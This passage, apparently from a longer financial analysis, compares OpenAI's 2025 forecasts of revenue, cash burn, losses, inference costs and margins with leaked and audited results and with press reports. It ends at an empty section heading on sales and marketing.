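Annualised revenue is still a looser measure than revenue in the accounts. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, notes that companies can base it on a quarter, a month or even a single day, and that OpenAI declined to explain its method. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, writes that OpenAI takes what it earns from active subscriptions and adds a projection, based on recent usage, of what customers who pay by use will spend over a year. If so, part of the figure is a forecast. The market research firm Sacra, in *OpenAI*, adds that the annualised figures leave out licensing revenue from Microsoft and large one-time deals, which the audited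 revenue should include. This could account for some of the remaining $0.3 billion in the calculation above, although slightly uneven growth would explain it just as well.

Altman caused a similar confusion at the start of that November. *Sam Altman says OpenAI's revenue is 'well more' than reports* (Ma, 2025) covers the chief executive's response to the figure of $13 billion a year. "Well more" was wrong for 2025 as a whole, because the audited total exceeded $13 billion by only half a percent, but it was right for current sales. On the steady path above, OpenAI was taking in about $1.4 billion in October, or $17 billion annualised. Altman probably had the annualised figure in mind, but anyone who raised a 2025 revenue forecast because of the remark made it less accurate.

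### Sales to SoftBank and through Microsoft

Purchases by a company's large shareholders can help it meet a revenue forecast. SoftBank paid OpenAI $867 million in 2025 and Microsoft paid $303 million, and both own large stakes in the company. Accounts disclose dealings with such businesses, known as related parties, separately because the terms may differ from those an unrelated customer would get.

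Cape Fear Advisors say plainly that the $13.07 billion of revenue includes both amounts, though they seem to be interpreting the leaked figures, not adding evidence. They are probably right about SoftBank. It has invested more than $34 billion in OpenAI since September 2024, according to City AM, so the much smaller $867 million is unlikely to be a payment for shares. It is more likely to be the part of the planned $3 billion a year that SoftBank actually spent.

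On that assumption, SoftBank supplied 6.6% of OpenAI's revenue, and sales to all other customers came to $12.2 billion. That is 5% above the autumn 2024 forecast, 4% below the early 2025 forecast and 6% below the summer 2025 forecast. OpenAI therefore beat both of the forecasts it made in 2025 by less than the amount SoftBank spent.

It would be unfair to mark those two forecasts down for this. OpenAI very likely counted on SoftBank's money when it made them, so removing that money only from the result makes the comparison inconsistent. SoftBank paid about $2.1 billion less than the $3 billion it had reportedly intended, and OpenAI still reached its total. The adjustment makes more sense for the autumn 2024 forecast, which OpenAI made before SoftBank's agent plans became public. That forecast was too low by 12.7% with SoftBank included and by 5% without it.

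The leaked figures don't show whether SoftBank would have bought as much if it did not own part of OpenAI, which is the more important issue for judging demand. The payments equal about 2.5% of what SoftBank has invested, so OpenAI may in effect have received a small part of that capital as sales. SoftBank may also have bought the products because it found them useful.

Microsoft's payments to OpenAI are smaller, but how OpenAI counts them matters more. Some customers buy OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud service. Sacra reports that for some of these sales, OpenAI records only the share it keeps as revenue, which is called net reporting. If a customer pays Microsoft $100 to use an OpenAI model and Microsoft passes on $20, OpenAI's revenue under net reporting is $20. Under gross reporting it would be $100, with an $80 expense for Microsoft's share. The profit or loss is the same either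 way. Anthropic uses gross reporting for its sales through cloud partners, so the two companies' revenues are not directly comparable.

Net reporting would distort the forecast errors only if OpenAI had forecast revenue on one basis and reported it on the other. Nothing in the coverage suggests a switch, and the close match between the summer 2025 forecast and the result makes a switch with a large effect unlikely. Because the reported figure is net, customers paid more than $13.07 billion for OpenAI's models in 2025, but the difference is not public.

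## Did OpenAI foresee its losses and cash burn?

OpenAI's cash burn in 2025 was close to its forecasts. It is harder to tell whether the company foresaw its operating loss, because the press reported no forecast of that measure for 2025. The summer 2025 documents projected a "loss" of $9 billion, less than half the audited operating loss of $20.92 billion, but that figure was very probably a forecast of cash burn.

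### Cash burn

In early 2025 OpenAI expected to burn about $7 billion that year. By the summer it had raised the forecast, though reports give slightly different figures. Reuters' *OpenAI's first-half revenue rises 16% to about $4.3 billion, The Information reports* (2025) puts the full-year target at $8.5 billion. Reuters' *OpenAI expects business to burn $115 billion through 2029, The Information reports* gives more than $8 billion, some $1.5 billion above the earlier projection. The Decoder, also citing The Information, gives more than $8 billion in its text and $9 billion in its table. The differences look like rounding, since $8.5 billion fits all of these figures.

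The result was about $8 billion, according to both The Decoder and the unnamed source who spoke to Babu and Rooprai.

| Forecast | Cash burn expected | Forecast error if OpenAI burned $8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | About $7 billion | +14% |
| Summer 2025, as a target of $8.5 billion | $8.5 billion | −6% |
| Summer 2025, as rounded in the press | $9 billion | −11% |

No autumn 2024 forecast of cash burn in 2025 is known, so the hardest test is missing.

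Cash burn is cash spent minus cash received, and both amounts are much larger than the burn itself, so a small percentage error in either becomes a larger one in the burn. If revenue is treated as cash received, the early 2025 forecast implied cash spending of $19.7 billion. OpenAI spent about $21.1 billion, or 7% more, and nearly $0.4 billion of extra revenue covered part of the excess. The summer forecast implied spending of $21.5 billion, which was 2% too high.

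By the summer, OpenAI also knew that it had burned $2.5 billion in the first half of the year, so its full-year target of $8.5 billion left $6 billion for the second half. It burned about $5.5 billion in that half, 8% less than the target implied. Doubling the first-half figure would have given a forecast of only $5 billion for the year, so OpenAI deserves some credit for foreseeing that its burn would accelerate.

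The evidence for the $8 billion cash-burn figure is weaker than the evidence for revenue. Zitron published no cash-flow statement, and the figure comes from what OpenAI told investors and from one anonymous source. Both reports date from February 2026, when OpenAI was seeking more than $100 billion in new funding and had a reason to look thrifty. The figure is also a round number. If OpenAI actually burned between $7.5 billion and $8.5 billion, it came in somewhere between 12% below its $8.5 billion target and exactly on it.

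Cash balances give a rough check on OpenAI's cash burn. The company had about $17.5 billion in cash and securities at the end of June 2025, according to Reuters, and about $40 billion at the end of the year. If it burned $5.5 billion in those six months, it would have needed about $28 billion from investors. That is plausible because OpenAI was in the middle of a very large funding round, but the year-end balance is a round number and could easily be off by a billion dollars or more.

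(The June figures also help with the two year-end balances of roughly $25 billion and $40 billion. In Zitron, in *OpenAI Burned $4.1 Billion More Than We Knew*, the June balance is $9.6 billion, again from The Information. If that was cash alone, OpenAI already held almost $8 billion in securities by then, which makes $15 billion in December less surprising.)

OpenAI's 2025 cash burn also depended on when it paid Microsoft, which it owed $3.64 billion at the end of the year. Had it paid half of that before New Year, it would have burned about $9.8 billion, more than any forecast in the table. There is no sign that OpenAI held back payments to meet its target. The debt equals about 77 days of its 2025 expenses to Microsoft, or fewer at its faster late-year pace of spending, which is within the normal range of payment terms between large companies.

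### The first half of 2025 and the second

The best evidence on what OpenAI and its shareholders could have expected comes from the company's results for the first half of 2025. The Information reported revenue of around $4.3 billion and cash burn of $2.5 billion, based on disclosures to shareholders. Digitimes' *OpenAI posts US$7.8b operating loss despite US$4.3b revenue in 1H25* gives the operating loss as $7.8 billion. Subtracting these figures from the full-year totals gives the second-half results, which OpenAI has not published separately. Amounts are in billions of dollars.

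| Measure | First half | Second half (derived) | Full year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4.3 | 8.8 | 13.07 |
| Total costs | 12.1 | 21.9 | 34.0 |
| of which research and development | 6.7 | 12.5 | 19.18 |
| of which sales and marketing | 2.0 | 3.7 | 5.73 |
| Operating loss | 7.8 | 13.1 | 20.92 |
| Stock compensation | 2.5 | about 3.5 | about 6 |
| Cash burn | 2.5 | 5.5 | about 8 |

Total first-half costs are revenue plus the operating loss, and full-year stock compensation is an estimate explained below. The first-half figures come from a shareholder disclosure, while the annual figures are audited, so the second-half column includes any year-end corrections OpenAI made to first-half costs.

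Revenue doubled from the first half of 2025 to the second while costs rose by 81%, so the operating loss per dollar of revenue fell from $1.81 to $1.50. Cash burn rose 2.2-fold, faster than both revenue and the operating loss. For each dollar of operating loss, OpenAI burned about 23 cents of cash in 2024, 32 cents in the first half of 2025 and 42 cents in the second. Costs that required no cash, or had not yet been paid, accounted for a shrinking share of its losses.

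Shareholders who read the first-half disclosure could have predicted a very large operating loss for the year. Doubling the first-half loss of $7.8 billion gives $15.6 billion, and scaling it in line with revenue, using the full-year revenue target of $13 billion, gives $23.6 billion. The audited operating loss falls between these estimates, somewhat nearer the higher one. Zitron wrote that OpenAI's losses were far higher than most people had believed, whereas Garfinkle thought the leaked numbers added little to what everyone already knew to be "directionally true". Garfinkle's reaction seems the better one for the operating loss, at least for shareholders. Zitron was writing about the $38.53 billion loss, most of which came from the fair-value charge.

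### Was the $9 billion a loss or cash burn?

Smith reports that the summer 2025 documents projected total spending of roughly $22 billion for the year against sales of $13 billion, "resulting in a net loss of $9 billion". Compared directly with the audited accounts, this forecast was badly wrong. Total costs were 55% higher than $22 billion, and the operating loss was 132% higher than $9 billion, even though the year was about half over when OpenAI showed investors the documents.

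The first-half results make that comparison very hard to believe. OpenAI had an operating loss of $7.8 billion by the end of June. If it expected to lose $9 billion for the whole year, it expected to lose only $1.2 billion in the second half. Its costs would have had to fall from $12.1 billion in the first half to $9.9 billion in the second while its revenue doubled, yet OpenAI was telling the same investors that its spending on computing would rise. Even if it had not closed its books for June when it prepared the documents, it must have known roughly how much it was losing.

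The $9 billion does match the forecast of cash burn from the same summer. So does the $22 billion, because sales of $13 billion plus a burn of $8.5 billion come to $21.5 billion. The Wall Street Journal's documents and The Information's table very likely contain the same projections. According to Smith, OpenAI expected to burn cash equal to 57% of its revenue in 2026. The Decoder's tables, taken from The Information, show the same percentage, with a burn of $17 billion on revenue of $30 billion.

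Another clue is in the later years of the same projections. Smith gives an *operating* loss of roughly $74 billion for 2028, while the summer forecast of cash burn for that year was $47 billion. OpenAI's planners evidently used two measures, and the operating loss was much larger. Presumably they also had an operating-loss forecast for 2025 that was well above $9 billion.

The $9 billion could also be an operating loss that excludes stock compensation, as OpenAI's loss forecasts did in autumn 2024. The first-half figures do not rule this out. On that measure the company lost about $5.3 billion in the first half, which would leave $3.7 billion for the second. But it would have been odd for OpenAI to plan for losses to shrink by 30% while it was buying more computing every month. It would also be a coincidence if the $9 billion operating loss equaled the cash-burn forecast.

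Cash spending is therefore by far the most likely meaning of the $22 billion in the documents. This reading changes the conclusion about total spending, because OpenAI spent about $21.1 billion in cash, 4% less than that figure, whereas its recorded costs were 55% more.

### From the operating loss to cash burn

If the $8 billion figure is right, OpenAI's operating loss exceeded its cash burn by almost $13 billion. A gap that large has to be explained before anyone can say that the forecast and the accounts are compatible.

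Stock compensation is the largest piece. The Information reported that OpenAI told investors stock compensation had cost $4.4 billion in 2024, more than five times as much as the year before and 119% of revenue. The company projected that it would fall to 45% of revenue in 2025, which is about $5.9 billion on revenue of $13 billion. Fortune (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, puts average stock compensation in 2025 at $1.5 million for each of roughly 4,000 employees, which comes to $6 billion.

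These two figures may not be independent, since the Journal had seen OpenAI's investor documents and could have worked out its average from the projection. A third estimate can be made without the projection. Stock compensation was $2.5 billion in the first half of 2025, according to Zitron's account of The Information's reporting, and just over $2.3 billion in the first quarter of 2026. If it grew at a steady rate from quarter to quarter, it was about $3.5 billion in the second half of 2025 and about $6 billion for the full year. A large one-off award late in the year would raise this, but $6 billion is a reasonable working figure. OpenAI therefore seems to have forecast its stock compensation accurately.

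Unpaid bills lowered OpenAI's 2025 cash burn only by the amount they increased over the year, because OpenAI also had to pay the bills left over from 2024. The leaked figures show that it owed Microsoft $3.64 billion at the end of 2025, but they don't include the balance at the start. If Microsoft accounted for half of OpenAI's costs in 2024, as it did in 2025, and OpenAI took just as long to pay, it would have owed about $1.3 billion at the start of 2025, and the increase would be about $2.3 billion. The actual increase could be as high as $3.64 billion, or close to zero if OpenAI was slower to pay in 2024.

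Computing credits are the largest uncertainty. Microsoft invested in OpenAI partly by promising computing instead of money. In *OpenAI Must Scale a Massive Money Mountain* (2024), Siegler pointed out that such credits make OpenAI's burn hard to calculate, and that some of the $6.6 billion round that autumn might also turn out to be credits.

The size of the credits in 2025 can only be inferred. The Financial Times' source gave an adjusted loss of about $8 billion, which excludes the fair-value charge and almost $11 billion of other non-cash costs. Stock compensation accounts for $6 billion of those other costs, which leaves about $4.8 billion for credits and other items. If the source started from the operating loss instead of the net loss, credits and other items come to $6.9 billion.

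Microsoft's filings suggest that few of those credits date from the end of the year. Microsoft had funded $11.6 billion of its $13 billion commitment to OpenAI by 30 September 2025, according to the filing quoted in Windows Central's *Microsoft obscures OpenAI's $11.5 billion loss last quarter*, and $11.7 billion by 31 December, according to Game Industry Library's (2026) summary of the next filing. If Microsoft counts a credit as funded when OpenAI uses it, OpenAI used at most about $0.1 billion of credits in the last quarter. But OpenAI could still have been using older credits if Microsoft counts them when it grants them. The first possibility would fit the rise in cash burn per dollar of loss in the second half of the year.

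Customers who pay in advance also reduce cash burn. A business that buys a year's subscription for $240 at the start of October gives OpenAI $240 in cash, but only $60 counts as 2025 revenue. The other $180 lowers OpenAI's cash burn for the year without lowering the year's loss. OpenAI sells annual plans to companies and its sales were growing fast, so prepayments very probably reduced its cash burn in 2025, but there is no public figure for them.

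Interest income, which the operating loss excludes, has the same effect. At a rate of 4%, the mid-year balance of $17.5 billion would earn $0.7 billion a year. Capital spending has the opposite effect, but at the pace of early 2026 it would be only about $0.2 billion a year.

Put together, in billions of dollars:

| Step | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Operating loss | 20.9 | Known, from the audited accounts |
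| Stock compensation | −6.0 | Estimated, fairly firm |
| Increase in unpaid bills to Microsoft | −2.3 | Estimated; only the year-end balance is known |
| Interest received | −0.7 | Estimated |
| Capital spending | +0.2 | Estimated from early 2026 |
| Computing credits, customer prepayments and everything else | −4.1 | Unexplained remainder |
| Cash burn | 8.0 | Reported from investor briefings and one anonymous source |

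Credits alone could account for the remaining $4.1 billion, so it is not alarming. The estimate of $4.8 billion to $6.9 billion for credits and other non-cash costs is somewhat larger than the remainder, and adding customer prepayments widens the gap. Either OpenAI's debt to Microsoft grew by less than $2.3 billion, or OpenAI paid out cash that the table omits, such as deposits to computing suppliers. The Financial Times' source may also have been loosely describing cash burn, in which case the inferred "credits" already include unpaid bills and prepayments, and the table counts nothing twice.

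The pattern was similar in 2024, on a smaller scale. OpenAI's operating loss was $8.78 billion, stock compensation was $4.4 billion and cash burn was about $2 billion, so OpenAI covered roughly $2.4 billion of the loss with neither shares nor immediate cash. That amount grew 2.9-fold to $6.9 billion in 2025, a little faster than total costs.

An operating loss of $20.92 billion and a cash burn of $8 billion can both be true, because reconciling them doesn't require an implausible value at any step. But this does not confirm the $8 billion figure, since the credits and unpaid bills are uncertain enough that a burn of $7 billion or $10 billion would fit almost as well.

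### How wrong was the loss forecast?

The error in the summer 2025 forecast depends almost entirely on what the $9 billion measured.

| If the $9 billion was | Result on the same measure | Forecast error |
|---|---|---|
| The full operating loss | $20.9 billion | +132% |
| The operating loss without stock compensation | About $14.9 billion | +66% |
| Cash burn | About $8 billion | −11% |

The last row is the most likely and the first is the least likely. Even under the middle assumption, part of the apparent miss comes from leaving out stock compensation, which OpenAI had forecast well. Adding the planned $5.9 billion of stock compensation to the $9 billion gives a planned operating loss of $14.9 billion. The audited figure was 41%, or about $6 billion, higher.

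The autumn 2024 documents give more detail about losses, although their figure for 2025 is missing. The Information's analysis of them, which Siegler quotes, put the loss excluding stock compensation at up to $14 billion in 2026, "nearly triple this year's expected loss", and at $44 billion in total from 2023 to 2028. The Decoder's *OpenAI investors face high risks, internal forecasts show* gives the same numbers.

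"This year" meant 2024, when OpenAI expected to lose about $5 billion. PC Gamer's *OpenAI's internal documents predict $14 billion loss in 2026 according to report* instead compares the $14 billion with early estimates for 2025, which would mean OpenAI had forecast a 2025 loss of roughly $5 billion. That seems to be a misreading of an old article, and it would make OpenAI's forecast look much more optimistic than it was.

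Interpolating between the 2024 and 2026 figures gives a better estimate of the 2025 forecast. If OpenAI expected its loss to grow by the same percentage in 2025 and 2026, the forecast for 2025 was about $8.4 billion, or $9.5 billion if it expected the loss to grow by the same dollar amount each year. The $44 billion total doesn't narrow this range because it also covers 2027 and 2028.

The autumn 2024 forecasts appear to be operating losses without stock compensation, and they count computing that OpenAI paid for with credits. Excluding stock compensation, the audited operating loss for 2024 was $4.4 billion, reasonably close to the $5 billion that OpenAI expected with three months of the year left. Cash burn in 2024 was only about $2 billion.

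On that measure OpenAI lost about $14.9 billion in 2025, between 57% and 78% more than the interpolated forecast. The interpolation could be wrong, since nothing obliged OpenAI to plan for smooth growth. But if $14 billion was the most it expected to lose in either year, the 2025 result was above the forecast whatever the exact number was. **OpenAI reached in 2025 a loss that it had told investors to expect in 2026.**

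The loss exceeded the plan even though revenue was $1.47 billion above forecast, so spending must have exceeded the plan by more than the loss did. Adding revenue to the loss gives implied spending, excluding stock compensation, of $20 billion to $21.1 billion in the plan and about $28 billion in the result, which is 33% to 40% higher. That is a serious miss for a plan made about three months before the year it covers, but it is much smaller than the errors that come from comparing a cash forecast with an accounting loss.

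According to Siegler, the same documents showed both a $14 billion loss and a profit for 2026, apparently because the profit figure spread the cost of training a model over several years. US accounting rules generally do not allow companies to spread research costs this way, so the projected loss was the better guide to the accounts that later leaked.

### What Microsoft's filing implied

Before OpenAI's accounts leaked, the closest thing to an official figure for its losses came from Microsoft, its largest supplier. Microsoft reported that losses from its investments in OpenAI had reduced its net income by $3.1 billion after tax in the quarter from July to September 2025. Thurrott's *OpenAI Lost $12 Billion in the Previous Quarter* reports that the loss in Microsoft's more detailed filing was $4.1 billion. Microsoft owned 32.5% of OpenAI at the time, so an analyst at the research firm Bernstein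 calculated that OpenAI had lost about $12 billion in three months. Dividing $4.1 billion by 32.5% gives $12.6 billion.

Windows Central put the loss at $11.5 billion, which is the after-tax figure of $3.1 billion divided by 27%, Microsoft's stake after OpenAI's restructuring in October. If Windows Central calculated it that way, it used the wrong profit figure and the wrong stake, and the two errors nearly cancelled out.

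Zitron took the disclosure as evidence that OpenAI's leaked results understated its costs. Assuming revenue of about $3.3 billion for the quarter, he calculated that operations must have cost more than $15 billion, and asked where the money was going. The audited accounts all but rule this out. OpenAI's costs for the whole second half totaled $21.9 billion, so spending over $15 billion from July to September would have left less than $7 billion for October to December, when it was serving more users and training more models. If the second half's $13.1 billion operating loss was split evenly, OpenAI lost about $6.5 billion a quarter, roughly half of what Microsoft's filing implied.

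The explanation is that Microsoft's figure is a share of OpenAI's net loss, which included the fair-value charge. Microsoft uses the equity method, which accounting rules prescribe for an investor with a large stake but no control, so it records its percentage of OpenAI's net profit or loss. The charge was already visible in the first half, when OpenAI's net loss was $13.5 billion, according to Zitron, or $5.7 billion more than its operating loss. A similar addition between July and September would account for most of the $12.6 billion, but this is an inference because OpenAI has not published that quarter's accounts.

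When an analyst at the bank UBS asked whether the $4.1 billion could be just Microsoft's share of OpenAI's losses, Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said it was "all due to our percentage of losses". Thurrott found her answer unsatisfying, but it is consistent with the fair-value explanation, because a non-cash charge is still part of the net loss that Microsoft has to share.

Estimating OpenAI's loss from Microsoft's number is also risky because the equity method limits the losses an investor can record. Tom's Hardware explains that once the investment's recorded value reaches zero, further losses go unrecorded unless the investor commits more funding. For example, an investor that pays $50 for 30% of a company and records $30 as its share of a $100 loss then carries the investment at $20. If the company loses another $100, the investor can generally record only the remaining $20. Tom's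 Hardware also notes that Microsoft's equity-method investments totaled less than $6 billion at the end of June. With so little left, Microsoft's recorded loss in a given quarter could depend on its own past payments as well as on OpenAI's results.

This line in Microsoft's accounts has little to do with OpenAI's operations. In the next quarter, October to December 2025, Microsoft reported that its investments in OpenAI had increased its net income by $7.6 billion, probably because the restructuring changed the value of its stake. OpenAI lost something like $6.5 billion on its operations in those three months, but dividing Microsoft's gain by its new 27% stake would imply a profit of $28 billion.

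## Which costs exceeded the plan, and why?

OpenAI spent $8.4 billion on inference in 2025, 27% more than it had forecast that summer. That summer it also expected to exceed its original 2025 training budget by about $2 billion. Inference and training together probably make up about half of its $34 billion in total costs. The press has not reported any forecasts for the other half except for stock compensation, which OpenAI predicted well.

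| Item | Forecast or goal for 2025 | Result | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | $6.6 billion (summer 2025) | $8.4 billion | +27% |
| Adjusted gross margin | 46% (probably summer 2025) | 33% | −13 percentage points |
| Training | About $7 billion (early 2025) | Not public; by summer OpenAI expected more than $9 billion | About +29%, going by the summer estimate |
| Sales and marketing | None known | $5.73 billion | Unknown |
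| Weekly ChatGPT users at the end of the year | 1 billion (goal) | About 900 million | About −10% |

The inference and margin figures come from *Why OpenAI, Anthropic Are Missing Their Own Margin Forecasts* (Muppidi, 2026), a newsletter from The Information that draws on OpenAI's financial forecasts. Unlike the sales and marketing figure, they are unaudited.

Higher inference costs than forecast explain the whole margin miss. At the planned margin of 46%, sales of $13 billion would leave about $7.0 billion for direct costs, and OpenAI had forecast $6.6 billion of inference. At the actual margin of 33%, direct costs were about $8.8 billion, including $8.4 billion of inference. Other direct costs were about $0.4 billion in both the plan and the result. Muppidi gives no date for the 46% figure, but this match suggests that it belongs to the summer forecast.

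OpenAI made that forecast with much of the year already behind it, so its error for the remaining months was larger than 27%. If inference costs rose in line with revenue, OpenAI had spent about $2.8 billion by the end of June, which left $3.8 billion of the forecast for the second half. On that assumption, it spent $5.6 billion in the second half, 47% more than forecast. Its revenue forecast for the same six months was off by only about 1%.

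### Why did inference cost more?

OpenAI told potential investors that demand had been higher than expected and that it had to buy more expensive access to servers. Cloud companies charge less for servers reserved long in advance than for the same servers at short notice. OpenAI was therefore paying a premium even though the average price of renting computing power fell during 2025. There is no public breakdown of how much of the $1.8 billion overrun came from higher prices and how much from heavier use.

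Higher demand is an odd explanation for the extra costs, because OpenAI's revenue beat the summer forecast by only about $70 million. API customers pay for what they use, so a surge in their use would have raised revenue too. Unless weak sales elsewhere offset that gain, most of the unexpected use must have come from free ChatGPT users or subscribers who pay a flat monthly fee.

New products probably made each user more expensive to serve. Muppidi mentions the video generator Sora, image generation, and reasoning models, which do a lot of extra computing before they answer. OpenAI also let people try some of the features that need more computing freely before it set limits. The image generator became hugely popular in spring 2025 for pictures in the style of the Japanese animation studio Ghibli. OpenAI already knew about that craze when it made its summer forecast, so the craze can explain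 why costs were high better than it can explain why they exceeded the forecast.

Sora's timing fits the overrun better, because OpenAI launched its Sora app that autumn, but its cost seems too small to be the main cause. Sevilla and colleagues estimate that people made about 330 million videos with the second version of Sora, and that these cost OpenAI roughly $250 million, or about 14% of the overrun. The Financial Times reports that OpenAI later shelved Sora along with other costly "side quests". By elimination, reasoning models and short-notice servers were probably the larger causes, but there are no figures for either.

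Free users cost OpenAI much more than Sora did. OpenAI spent $3.9 billion of its inference budget on free users and $4.5 billion on paying ones. Only about 5% of ChatGPT's weekly users pay, so each free user cost roughly $5 over the year. Each paying user cost about $90 to $100, but that figure includes computing for API customers, so it overstates the cost of an ordinary subscriber.

PitchBook (2026) estimates the cost of serving free users at about $2.9 billion, but it gives the number of non-paying users as 910 million, which is the number of all weekly users. The $3.9 billion figure is more credible because it comes from OpenAI's own documents.

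The $3.9 billion explains why OpenAI's margin is low, but most of it does not explain why the margin was lower than planned, because OpenAI knew in the summer that about 19 in 20 users paid nothing and must have budgeted for them. Free use contributed to the shortfall only where it exceeded OpenAI's forecast, and no public forecast for 2025 separates free users from paying ones.

### The missed goal of one billion users

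ChatGPT fell at least 10% short of OpenAI's goal of one billion weekly users by the end of 2025. It was still approaching 900 million in December, according to Sevilla and colleagues, and The Decoder reports that it had 910 million in February 2026, a record at the time.

ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users when The Decoder reported on the summer forecasts, so OpenAI needed another 300 million in about four months to reach its goal of one billion. It gained about 200 million. A later Decoder article says that GPT-5, released in August 2025, allegedly caused the slowdown, and that its "warmer" successors, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, reportedly sped growth up again. Altman told staff in a memo that ChatGPT was again growing by 10% a month.

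At that rate, ChatGPT would have passed one billion weekly users within about two months, but The Decoder's *OpenAI burned through $1.22 per dollar earned* reports that it averaged 905 million in the first quarter of 2026. Either the faster growth did not last or Altman was measuring something other than weekly users. Garfinkle reports that ChatGPT reached a billion *monthly* users in June 2026, but that number is easier to reach because it includes people who open the app only once or twice a month.

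Fewer users should have meant lower inference costs. If OpenAI's summer cost forecast assumed one billion weekly users at the end of the year, its inference cost per user was about 40% higher than planned. The forecast quite possibly assumed fewer users than that, which would make the gap smaller, but the cost per user was still well above plan unless OpenAI had budgeted for only about 700 million.

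### How a company can beat its revenue forecast and miss its margin

A hypothetical chatbot company has 100 subscribers who pay $10 each, and 2,000 free users. It expects each subscriber to cost $3 in computing and each free user to cost 10 cents. Then two more people subscribe than expected, and the free users discover a feature that raises their cost to 15 cents each.

| | Plan | Result |
|---|---|---|
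| Revenue | $1,000 | $1,020 |
| Computing for subscribers | $300 | $306 |
| Computing for free users | $200 | $300 |
| Gross profit | $500 | $414 |
| Gross margin | 50% | 41% |
| Margin on subscribers alone | 70% | 70% |

The company beats its revenue forecast by 2% but misses its margin forecast by nine percentage points, even though it earns as much on each subscriber as planned. A change of five cents per free user is enough to cause the miss because the company has 20 free users for every subscriber, about the same ratio as OpenAI.

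OpenAI planned a gross profit of about $6.0 billion but made about $4.3 billion, on slightly more revenue than planned. Meanwhile, it kept a larger share of revenue after the cost of running models for paying users, which it calls its compute margin. *OpenAI sees better margins on business sales, report says* (Bergen, 2025) cites figures from The Information showing that this margin rose from 52% at the end of 2024 to 70% in October 2025. For every $20 these users paid, OpenAI therefore spent $9.60 on running the models at the end of 2024 and $6 ten months later.

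The 70% figure came from one unnamed person, but it is consistent with the other reported figures. If paying users cost $4.5 billion on revenue of $13.07 billion, the full-year compute margin was 66%. That is between the two reported margins and closer to the later one, when sales were higher. With PitchBook's lower estimate for free users, paying users would have cost $5.5 billion and the margin would have been only 58%, which is harder to reconcile with a rise to 70% by October.

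The margin on paying users is the better guide to whether OpenAI loses money on each new customer, and OpenAI clearly does not. But that margin is the wrong measure of the whole business, because nearly all subscribers start as free users, so the cost of serving free users is partly a cost of gaining subscribers.

### Why do the accounts show a margin of 43%?

The audited cost of revenue was $7.5 billion, which gives a gross margin of 43% instead of the 33% OpenAI reported to investors. This cost is also $0.9 billion less than the reported cost of inference alone. If both cost figures are right, OpenAI must have recorded at least $0.9 billion of inference elsewhere in its accounts.

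Computing for free users is the part most likely to be recorded outside cost of revenue. Free and paying users get the same service from the same servers, which supports counting it as cost of revenue, but a company can also treat it as marketing. In a discussion around a comment by simonw on the technology forum Hacker News, one participant suggested that a company could charge some of it to research and development if free users produce data that is useful for research. The participant also noted that when training and inference share a data centre, the company has to estimate how to divide the bill, which leaves "room to juice the numbers a little".

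OpenAI's gross margin depends heavily on this choice. The next table shows what the margin in the audited accounts would be if all computing costs for free users were included in cost of revenue.

| Free users' computing already in cost of revenue | Room left there for costs other than inference | Gross margin with all free users counted |
|---|---|---|
| All $3.9 billion | None; $0.9 billion too much | Impossible |
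| $3.0 billion | $0 | 36% |
| Half, about $2.0 billion | $1.0 billion | 28% |
| None | $3.0 billion | 13% |

The 36% is an upper limit because it is based on the full cost of revenue, which almost certainly includes expenses other than inference, such as payment fees and customer support.

The biggest other item may be Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue, reportedly 20%, though neither company is known to have confirmed that rate. Sevilla and colleagues leave this payment out of their margin estimates but say that under the usual accounting rules it belongs in cost of revenue. At 20% of all revenue, it would be $2.6 billion. Zitron's *Here's How Much OpenAI Spends On Inference* describes leaked documents that show much smaller payments of $866 million for the first nine months of 2025, or about $1.3 billion for the year if the fourth quarter matched the third.

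Adding even the smaller amount, $1.3 billion, to the $4.5 billion for paying users leaves $1.7 billion in cost of revenue for free users and everything else. At least $2.2 billion of the computing for free users would then be outside cost of revenue, and the margin would be at most 26% if all computing for free users were included. OpenAI's adjusted margin is higher, at 33%, presumably because it leaves out the payments to Microsoft.

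Obsolete's *Ed Zitron Just Disproved the Core Claim Behind His AI Bubble Case* accepts the 43% as reported and argues that the accounts show "definitively" that ChatGPT brings in far more than it costs to run, free users included. The 43% cannot prove that, because it seems to leave out some of the computing for free users. The claim is probably still true, since revenue exceeded the reported inference cost for *all* users by $4.7 billion, but that evidence comes from figures OpenAI gave investors, not from the audit.

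The two margins also moved in opposite directions between 2024 and 2025, with OpenAI's adjusted margin falling from 40% to 33% and the audited one rising from 28% to 43%. A change in what OpenAI counts could explain much of this. Muppidi writes that inference costs quadrupled in 2025, which puts them at about $2.1 billion in 2024. Even if OpenAI had kept its year-end compute margin of 52% throughout 2024, paying users would have cost it $1.8 billion that year, leaving only $0.3 billion for free users. In 2025, free users cost $3.9 billion, about 13 times as much. Free use of ChatGPT grew quickly that year, but surely not enough to explain such an increase.

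The 2024 figures therefore probably leave out most of the cost of computing for free users. If so, OpenAI's margin fell by less than the reported drop from 40% to 33%, or did not fall at all, and inference costs did not actually quadruple. OpenAI still missed its 46% margin forecast. It spent only $4.5 billion on inference for paying users in 2025, so its $6.6 billion forecast must have included free users too.

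### A third figure for inference

Zitron's leaked documents give a much higher inference cost than either OpenAI's investor figures or its accounts. They show that OpenAI spent $8.67 billion on inference on Microsoft's Azure cloud service from January to September 2025. That is more than the $8.4 billion OpenAI reported for the whole year across all its suppliers. If the last quarter cost as much as the third, the Azure total for the year was about $12.3 billion.

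The audited accounts show that OpenAI's expenses to Microsoft outside research and development came to $6.6 billion for the full year, and some of that may be Microsoft's share of revenue. That is too little to cover the inference spending, so at least $2.1 billion of the nine-month figure must be in research and development, and probably more than $5 billion of the full-year figure.

This could well be correct accounting. Researchers constantly run models to test them and to generate training data for new ones, and a cloud company may record all of that as inference because the servers do the same work as when they serve customers. OpenAI could also have recorded some of its free users' computing as a research cost. The first explanation seems more likely for most of the money, because OpenAI's own $8.4 billion total covers both paying and free users. In that case, Zitron's figures and OpenAI's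 can both be right, but only OpenAI's measure the cost of serving customers.

Zitron concluded from these documents that OpenAI was spending more on inference than it earned in revenue. Even if all $12.3 billion had been spent on inference for customers, that would have been 94% of 2025 revenue, so his conclusion would be wrong for the year as a whole. The notes to the accounts may settle this if they show where OpenAI records the cost of computing for free users.

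### Sales and marketing

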